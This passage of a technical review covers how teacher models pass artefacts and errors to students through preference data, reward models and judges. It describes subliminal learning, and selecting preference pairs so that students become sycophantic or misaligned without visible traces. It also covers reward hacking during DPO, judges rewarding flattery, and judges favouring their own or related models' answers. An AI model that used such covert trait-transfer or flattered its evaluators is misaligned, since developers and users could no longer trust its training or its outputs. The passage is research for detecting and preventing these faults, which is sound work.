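It isn't clear which features provide the shortcut. Wang and colleagues started with the pairs in which the dataset's chosen answer beat the student's, where 51 per cent of attacks succeeded, and corrected for one suspected feature at a time. The rate was 49 per cent after matching the average length of the two answers, 60 per cent after stripping out stray formatting, and 53 per cent after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. None of these corrections came close to repairing the damage, and with 100 test requests, changes of this size could be chance.

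Another explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. The students had already trained on safety data, so some of their answers must have been sound refusals. Training that always rejects the student's answer makes those refusals less likely too. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the shortcut, because the pairs in which it was easiest to tell which model wrote each answer were also the ones whose labels nobody checked. Labelling the pairs with a reward model that could prefer either GPT-4o's answer or the student's would help to tell the two explanations apart.

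The advantage of the student's own answers also depends on the measure. A cruder test in the paper counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. The pool of eleven models was the safest source on that test for five students and tied for safest for the sixth. On both measures, automatically rejecting the student's answer was worse than letting a reward model choose from a pool.

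### A single pair of generators

The size rule avoids using the student's answers, but one model still writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares this rule with the original preference data for a small OLMo 2 model, in which many models wrote the answers and a judge ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from two models of one family, labelled by model size. The student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, averaged 38.75 per cent on four benchmarks before DPO.

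| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Median extra length, in characters | Change in student's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |

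The five single pairs changed the student's score by an average of −0.14 points. Six other students also did better with the original data than with the pair of Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Length can't fully explain these results, though it is an obvious shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. The OLMo pairs have no length gap and did worse than the Qwen pairs, and the version of DPO in these experiments divides each answer's implicit reward by its length to weaken the effect of length.

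The researchers therefore looked for other signs of authorship in answers to GSM8K problems. They recorded eleven features, such as bold text, bullet points and a box around the final answer, and trained a classifier on these alone. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83 per cent for a pair of OLMo models whose answers differed little in length, and 100 per cent for another pair that the researchers selected as an extreme case. According to the proposition about artefacts, more data from the same two models would not make such differences fade.

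There was a similar sign during training. Students gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward about 27 percentage points more often with single pairs than with the original data, yet they did worse on the benchmarks. The researchers interpret this as evidence of reward hacking, assuming that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers stayed the same. But they replaced all the answers, so the gap may have changed. A 32-billion-parameter model's answers may be easier to tell from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's partly because they are much better.

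The researchers didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain the students. They considered this impractical because the features that matter vary between mathematics, code and other prompts, and nobody can list them all in advance. Their classifier shows that a shortcut was available on grade-school arithmetic, but not that the students used it or that it caused their low scores. In an indirect test, using more generators to write the answers improved most of the students.

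The OLMo pairs suggest another possible cause. Their rejected answers came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a more fully trained version of the same student, which solved 67 per cent of GSM8K problems while the student solved 52 per cent. Training the student to avoid those answers may have suppressed good behaviour, as Geng and colleagues suspected when they paired two very strong models. The pairs from OLMo 2 32B and 1B were the best of the five for a Qwen2 student with 1.5 billion parameters, which gained 1.32 points. So the rejected answers may do more harm when they resemble the student's own writing, which would also fit the safety results. But this can't be a general rule, because SPIN always rejects the student's own answers and still improves the student.

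### Why delta learning did better elsewhere

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs labelled by model size matched the judged Tülu 3 data. When they repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, and OLMo 2's own preference data raised it to 54.8. Both studies compared single pairs with judged data from the same project but came to opposite conclusions.

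The studies differ in the size gap between their paired generators. Qwen 2.5 3B is twice the size of the model it was paired with, while the ratios in the later study run from 3 to more than 50. Models of similar size in the same family probably share more habits, and shared habits cancel out when their answers are paired. The students also differ, since most in the later study had fewer than 5 billion parameters. But student size alone can't explain the results, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student lost 2.99 points after training on a single pair and gained 1.14 with the original data.

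The two studies also use different benchmarks. About a third of the Tülu student's total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge can reward style. The later study has no such test. The student's average on the other ten benchmarks still rose by more than four points, so style can't explain most of the gain.

The amount of training may matter more than any of these. In the later study, the highest of the usual learning rates often made students much worse when they trained on single pairs, so the researchers had to extend their search to much lower rates. Geng and colleagues' theorem guarantees improvement only for a limited amount of training, and a student that quickly learns to recognise the generators might reach that limit early. No experiment has yet varied the generators, the student and the learning rate one at a time.

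*Decomposing the Delta* found a more favourable result for long mathematical solutions. The student was Nemotron-8B, which already reasoned well. The rejected answers to 16,500 problems always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model. As the chosen answers came from increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters, the student's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its science and programming scores rose steadily.

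A judge's ratings of the solutions suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average gap in how well each step followed from the one before was 0.96 when s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions and 2.08 when the largest model did. In this experiment, a wide gap between generators apparently gave the student more to learn from. Every model had the same instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, which may have left less room for differences in format.

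Another experiment in the paper directly tested the effect of factual errors. Nemotron-4B wrote both answers to each of 3,500 problems, so the chosen and rejected answers had the same author. The researchers built four sets of pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong answers. Training on any of the four raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. The gain was largest when the chosen answers were right and the rejected ones wrong, but the score rose even when this was reversed.

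The paper concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. This may be right, but the student improved whichever way the labels pointed, so the gain could also come partly from further training on this kind of problem. In Geng and colleagues' comparison of a model with its smaller sibling, reversing the labels lowered the student's score. The paper's four sets do show that getting the labels right raised its student's score by at most 1.1 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with answer keys, making every label wrong lowered the score by 9.8 points. The students and tests differ, but a wrong final answer seems to do much less harm in a preference pair than in an answer key.

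The ratings also helped the researchers pick useful pairs. The 5,000 pairs whose answers differed most in the coherence of their steps trained the student about as well as all 16,500 did.

### What students absorb besides format

A student can also take on a teacher's preferences about other models' answers, which matters if the student later labels preference pairs. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B answer 52,000 everyday prompts, then used SFT to train students on the answers. They then asked the students to choose between pairs of answers by other models.

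After training on Mixtral's answers, Llama-2-7B chose the longer answer 64.4 per cent of the time, 3.5 points more than before. It also favoured answers by Mixtral-based models 2.3 points more often and answers by Llama-based models 3.3 points less often. Training Mixtral on Llama's answers shifted its preferences between the two model families the other way, by 3.5 and 4.4 points, and cut its agreement with human judgements by 9.9 points, to 57.4 per cent. The largest increase in agreement between two models was 13.2 points, after one had trained on the other's text.

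Students did not inherit every change from their teachers. Both models wrote answers more than twice as long after training on the other's text. If each had simply moved towards its teacher's usual length, one of them would have written shorter answers. A larger Llama model's score on a measure of bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent after training on Llama-2-7B's answers. On other measures, students became less biased even when their teacher was more biased. Toxic output increased for five of the six combinations of student and teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that the students may have forgotten some of their earlier safety training, in which case the cause would be the prompts or the training itself rather than the teacher's answers.

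### Traits that leave no visible trace

Length, headings and refusals are visible in the data, but a student can also acquire a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect as *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A teacher told "You love owls" continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else. A student that starts from the same base model and trains on the remaining lists then names the owl as its favourite animal.

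The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. After training on about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when all its weights could change. With the smallest version of a low-rank adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change, it named the cat 87 per cent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect was peculiar to such adapters, but Feng and colleagues found that penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened it. Adding more lists did too, though repeating the same lists did not have the same effect. They suspect that anything that pushes the student towards a simple solution helps, since "love cats" is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number patterns.

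Preference pairs can transmit a trait in a similar way even if no model writes anything new. In a method called logit-linear selection, a teacher scores the pairs in an existing dataset with and without an instruction $s$:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_T(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi_T(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_T(y_l \mid x)}$$

The score $w$ is high if the instruction makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose the teacher assigns the chosen answer to a question about gardening twice the probability of the rejected one, but six times the probability when instructed to love owls. Then $w$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs, with their original labels, and trains the student on them with DPO. Each pair may look unremarkable, but the set as a whole favours whatever the instruction favours.

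Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, applied the method to Tulu 2.5, a collection of real preference data, and selected subsets that made students sycophantic or misaligned. The traits also passed to students built on models other than the teacher. Hu and colleagues could also often recover a hidden trait by searching for an instruction under which the original model would best explain the data. In their tests on number lists, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal.

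In Feng and colleagues' experiments with selected pairs, raising DPO's $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, strengthened the hidden trait, and the trait did not appear when $\beta$ was small. According to the formula for fixed pairs, visible habits should instead grow as $\beta$ falls. A developer who raises $\beta$ to limit an exaggerated style could therefore strengthen a hidden trait, although nobody has tested both effects on one dataset.

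Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model. Number lists transmit traits most strongly when the two models share one. Transfer between different base models is easier to find when the teacher answers ordinary instructions. However, Feng and colleagues report that people and judges can often spot faint signs of the preference in those answers, even after filtering. If so, the answers carry an ordinary bias that is hard to see.

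### Labels without the teacher's text

In most of these experiments, the student trained on text that the teacher had written or another model had supplied. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) instead used text the student had written itself. The student, a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A copy of the same model acted as judge and computed how much more probable each continuation became when the judge's instructions included a love of cats. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

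After DPO, the student gave "cat" a higher probability than a control model did on 80 per cent of test questions. This fell to 2 per cent when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The figures were 96 and 4 per cent for lions, but only 44 and 28 per cent for pandas.

Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit of information. But the judge also chose which two of the five continuations to use. There are 20 possible ordered pairs, so each choice can carry up to 4.3 bits. The judge's score also subtracts a neutral judge's score to isolate the love of cats, which no developer would do in normal training.

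The result did not hold with a more ordinary judge, which compared two continuations and named the one it preferred. For all three animals, students trained on this judge's labels usually showed less preference for the target than students trained on the reversed labels. A judge fine-tuned to favor the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores could pass on a preference in GRPO without that subtraction. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was its probability under a judge that favoured a particular animal. Each run was paired with another whose judge favoured a different animal. Out of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal.

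The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. In several combinations with a reliable shift, the student's actual answers did not measurably change. But this experiment includes a direct test, which the work on style lacks. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the twin judges, and the transfer disappeared.

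Judges told to love an animal favoured invented words that shared letters with its name. Those judging numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, and much of this pattern remained when they were told to hate the animal instead. The hidden signal therefore came partly from the mere presence of the animal's name in the instructions.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. These judges still had distinctive preferences among the lists, but the lists they favoured did not move the student towards the animal. Within a family, the same procedure also transferred more worrying traits. Judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed some of those dispositions on to students, even though the students' training data contained no text written by the judges.

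## Audits of released datasets, reward models and evaluations

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the errors in the experiments described so far, but the datasets and models that developers download also contain unintended faults. Auditors find these by reading examples, having a judge repeat the labelling, or testing a finished model on pairs of answers that differ in one known respect.

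### UltraFeedback's inverted scores

In *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 scored 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts on four separate qualities. In another pass, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing Notus*, Zephyr's developers used the overall score to decide which answer to mark as chosen when they trained Zephyr, an early open chat model.

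Staff at Argilla, which makes software for reviewing datasets, found a fault in UltraFeedback by sorting the chosen answers by score and reading those at the top. Many had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. One of the developers, dvsrepo (2023), reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores. In one example, the prompt asked for a customer service chatbot for a bank, and according to the critique the model had written nothing.

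To count such cases, a colleague used a program to classify the critiques as positive or negative. About 1,800 chosen answers, roughly 3 per cent of the prompts, had a score of 10 and a negative critique. The documentation that dvilasuero edited for Notus, a model trained on a corrected version of the data, gives about 2,000. The true number may be higher, because the program rated the critique of the blank answer as 99 per cent likely to be positive.

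No other answer can outscore a 10, so the chosen answer in these pairs is often the worst one for the prompt. A student trained on them learns to prefer a blank or evasive answer to an attempt.

Notus's developers replaced the overall score with the average of the four quality scores, which changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases. Picking at random from the four answers would have changed it in 75 per cent. The inverted scores affect only about 3 per cent of prompts, so most of the changes came from using a different score from the same judge. Notus followed Zephyr's training recipe and beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, but with so many labels changed, the comparison can't show how much harm the inverted scores did.

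When the four qualities conflict, a single label also has to favor some over others. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that this happens when the more helpful answer is the less safe one. If a detailed answer to a dangerous request is labeled better than a cautious one, the student learns to put helpfulness ahead of safety, even though nobody wrote that rule down.

### Re-judging orca_dpo_pairs

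The 12,859 pairs in Intel's orca_dpo_pairs have a different weakness, which is that GPT-4's answer is automatically labeled as preferred. Argilla published a cleaning procedure that has an OpenAI model judge each pair. The procedure first shuffles the two answers so that their position doesn't influence the judgment, and records the original order.

Such a check can find pairs in which LLaMA-13B wrote the better answer. These pairs teach the student to avoid good answers. The check can also find ties, where the two answers are equally good and differ mainly in style, so the pair teaches the student to write like GPT-4. A third fault is overlap with a benchmark, which a judge can't detect. Finding it requires comparing the prompts with the test questions. Training on test questions can raise a student's score without improving its answers to new questions.

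A judge makes mistakes too, so the number of labels it disputes is not the number that are wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels, or 643, are wrong, and the judge picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time. It would dispute 579 of the wrong labels, but also 1,222 correct ones. A developer who reversed every disputed label would have 1,286 wrong labels, twice as many as before. Deleting the disputed pairs instead would leave only 64 wrong labels, but would remove 14 per cent of the dataset.

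### Error rates in reference answers

Widely used reference answers contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11 per cent of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and about 20 per cent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on individual steps in mathematical solutions. If the errors in PRM800K were random and equally common for good and bad steps, $J$ would be 0.6, and a student would still learn in the right direction. A consistent misunderstanding among the annotators would be more harmful. People wrote these references and the text-to-SQL queries with the 62 per cent error rate, so the figures don't show how often a frontier model's stored answers are wrong.

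Even when a reference answer is correct, the program that checks answers against it can reject right ones. In an audit of 226,000 outputs that such checkers had rejected, 38.5 per cent were right, and most of these wrongful rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. Another audit tested checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of them, depending on the configuration. A student model trained on these errors learns to use the reference's notation.

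In a more serious fault, one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger, so a student could earn the reward with a wrong count.

Replacing the program with a language model changes the kind of error, because the model also accepts wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. The earlier formula gives a $J$ of about 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the model.

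### What reward models prefer

A fault in a dataset matters if a model learns from it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of trained models directly. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a dataset of roughly 77,000 preference pairs. They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

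The researchers studied five features common in model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature they built 100 counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same question differ mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, not the original, so that both answers would contain the traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human preference. The vagueness questions required expert knowledge, so the researchers judged those themselves.

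The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the rate of disagreement was above 50 per cent. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 per cent of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 per cent and 20.9 per cent.

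A preference for a feature is not always a fault, because people may share it. The reward models chose lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people chose them about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6 per cent of those pairs. Sycophancy was mainly a problem for the judges, which chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Noise in the human votes accounts for some of the 39.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 per cent. The actual rate was 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy, although voters could declare a tie, which lowers the figure. The majority vote on any single pair is therefore a weak standard for these two features. The overall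 percentages are more reliable, since random voting would not lead people to reject the longer version two-thirds of the time.

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was a list, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, they measured how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with which answer the reward models and people preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

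The researchers think that reward models amplify slight regularities in their training data. This explanation fits lists and jargon better than length and vagueness. Length and vagueness correlated with the Skywork labels about as much as with people's votes on the counterfactual pairs, so the training labels apparently did not favour long or vague answers. The reward models still chose the vague version about 61 per cent of the time.

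### Training the biases away

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested a remedy, counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

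| Feature | Change in how often models choose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would explain. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

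The theory of artefacts explains why the remedy can overshoot. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the rejected answer, which creates an artefact in the opposite direction. This helps when a reward model overvalues a feature, but the reward models' preference for lists already matched people's, and their preference for sycophancy was already weaker than people's. The extra training therefore pushed both away from human preferences. A developer would have to measure human preferences before deciding which features to penalise. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a student with the repaired reward models, so the benefit to students is unknown.

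### Preferences from before the preference data

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model and can keep that model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion.

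Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. When one developer trained a reward model on each using the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

The difference was already present in the language models. To measure it, Christian and colleagues treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that had trained on some reward. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities then gives the implicit reward, as in DPO. Very unlikely words can have extreme ratios, so they weighted each ratio by the word's average probability:

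$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the word and $q$ is Llama's. Among about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for small versions of the two models and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families. The same split between agency and communion appeared in the probabilities of the purely pretrained models, so instruction tuning did not create it.

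The researchers then trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed constant. On another dataset, Unified Feedback, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

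This complicates the findings in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which averages its main results over four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. All four were trained on the same Skywork collection that left a gap in the experiments by Christian and colleagues. A preference for vague answers may therefore come partly from the underlying language models, which would explain why the training labels don't account for it. But Christian and colleagues studied values in one-word answers, not style in long ones, so nobody has shown this. If it is true, cleaning the teacher's answers would remove only part of the bias.

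### Judges that favour their own students

Judges are also used to score finished students. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the teacher in one of three ways: they may be the same model, one may have been trained from the other or on its output, or they may belong to the same model family. In each case, the student can pick up habits from the teacher that the judge rates highly.

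In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used SFT to train copies of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared the trained models two at a time on questions from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a harder set of 500 prompts. The judges for each pair were the two models that had written its training answers.

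Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that the student of teacher $i$ wins when teacher $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right), \qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar W_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each student wins 60 per cent of the time under its own teacher and 40 per cent under the other's, the score is 20 per cent. The table gives the measured scores.

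| The two teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, but the formula can't show which judge is responsible. Because one student's win is the other's loss, both halves of the formula measure the same disagreement between the judges, which need not come from bias. Suppose one judge is accurate and correctly gives its own student 70 per cent of the wins, while the other judges at random and gives each student 50 per cent. The score is then 21 per cent. If the accurate judge's student had been worse, the score would have been negative.

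A smaller test with human labels provides better evidence of bias. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other was 17.8 points higher than the rate of the opposite mistake. An inaccurate but unbiased judge would make both mistakes equally often. Changing GPT-4's instructions did not help, but calibrating its scores on separate examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

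Leakage also varied with the relationship between teacher and judge. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average leakage score was 23.6 per cent when the judges were the teachers themselves. It was 19.3 to 22.3 per cent when the students had learned from an intermediate model trained on a judge's answers. The score was 8.9 per cent with judges from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 2.8 per cent with judges from a different series in the same families (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The last figure may be low partly because weaker judges make more random choices.

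The leakage seems to occur through style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove the students' style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4 per cent of the time.

The training method mattered even more. The average score was 23.6 per cent when students trained with SFT on the teachers' own text, but only 5.2 per cent when the teachers just chose between two answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO. This weakens Sharma and colleagues' evidence that copying GPT-4's answers works as well as learning from its preferences, because GPT-4 was also the judge in that comparison and the leakage results suggest that it would have favoured the students that copied it.

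### How much self-preference is left

Judges may also prefer answers they wrote themselves. A judge that writes better answers than other models should often choose its own, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test comparisons. For each judge, they took the win rate it gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate the panel gave those answers. The difference was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters but only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion, which suggests that small models are much more biased.

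But a small model may simply be a poor judge. If it votes at random, it gives itself half the wins, and if its answers deserve only 8 per cent of them, it appears to have a bias of 42 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor. Real self-preference is the amount by which the judge favours its own inferior answer over the other model's:

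$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for own inferior answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's inferior answer})$$

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, in percentage points.

| Judge's size | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

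With the control, the larger judges show more bias towards their own answers than the smallest judges do, which reverses the pattern. The smallest judges vote for their own bad answers most often, but they are just as likely to vote for bad answers from other sources. The larger judges make fewer mistakes overall, but their mistakes favour their own answers.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. On news summarisation, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. But the remaining bias is sometimes large. On MMLU, seven of eleven judges still favoured themselves, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so by 23.3 points.

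On open-ended tasks, the control still relies on models to judge which answer is worse, and models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A panel of three may therefore share a bias that neither study would detect.

Roytburg and colleagues studied judges that assess their own answers rather than their students' answers, so their result doesn't refute preference leakage. But the main experiment on leakage has no equivalent control. A similar test could compare the judge's mistakes when grading its own student with its mistakes when grading an unrelated student that answered equally badly.

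### From correlation to cause

An audit of a dataset can show what a student could learn from it, but not whether the student learned it. Responses with lists are chosen more often in the Skywork pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs favor lists. The models may have had this bias before training on the pairs, so testing them only afterward can't show whether the pairs caused it. Counterfactual augmentation can't show this either, because new data can weaken a bias whatever its origin.

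Establishing the cause takes at least two training runs from the same language model, one on the original pairs and one on a version in which lists win and lose equally often, with everything else as similar as possible. The difference between the two reward models would be the effect of the data. Repeating both runs on another language model would show how much the result depends on the starting model. Christian and colleagues varied the language model and the source of the data but did not remove a particular artefact from a dataset.

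Audits of verifiers usually test a fixed set of outputs, but a student's outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68 per cent of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. A verifier could therefore pass an audit on the student's first outputs and later accept most of the student's mistakes.

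## Tests of ways to keep teacher errors out

A developer who finds a fault in a teacher's answers can change the data before training, replace labels while the student trains, or use an algorithm designed to tolerate errors. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but usually against only one or two of the errors a teacher can pass on.

### A limit on differences in length

Length is the easiest artefact to detect, because a program can measure it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a fifth of its judge-labelled pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For pairs labelled by model size, the figure was 564. Students trained on such pairs write much longer answers, which helps with reasoning problems but makes a chat model tiresome to read. For the versions of Olmo 3 that answer directly, the developers therefore removed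 chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. They tried several limits and chose the final model by its scores, the length of its answers and their own impressions.

The filter made the student's answers much shorter. It also lowered scores on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH, where longer working helps, but in informal comparisons the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers. After the later reinforcement learning stage, the student trained on the filtered data performed better, and its training was steadier. The developers suspect that a small student with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer makes better use of those tokens if it starts out concise.

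The length filter targets one artefact and doesn't check whether either answer is correct. It also limits how much the two answers differ in length, but not which one is longer. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer in every remaining pair, length still predicts every label. Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings showed how far a student can exaggerate a small, consistent difference, so the filter's success in Olmo 3 may not carry over to other datasets.

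### More generators

Length is one of many traits that can reveal which model wrote an answer. Pairing the student's own answers and scoring them with a reward model avoids this problem because both answers come from the same model. Drawing answers from a larger pool of models could also help, since in theory it weakens the link between any one model's traits and the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested this second approach with nine generators and no judge.

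Size is a poor guide to quality across model families (Gemma 2 2B, for example, outperforms Qwen1.5 4B), so the researchers sorted the generators into high, middle and low tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a programming test. For each prompt, they picked two tiers, drew a model from each, and marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows each student's average change in score after DPO, in percentage points.

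| Student | Average of single pairs | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

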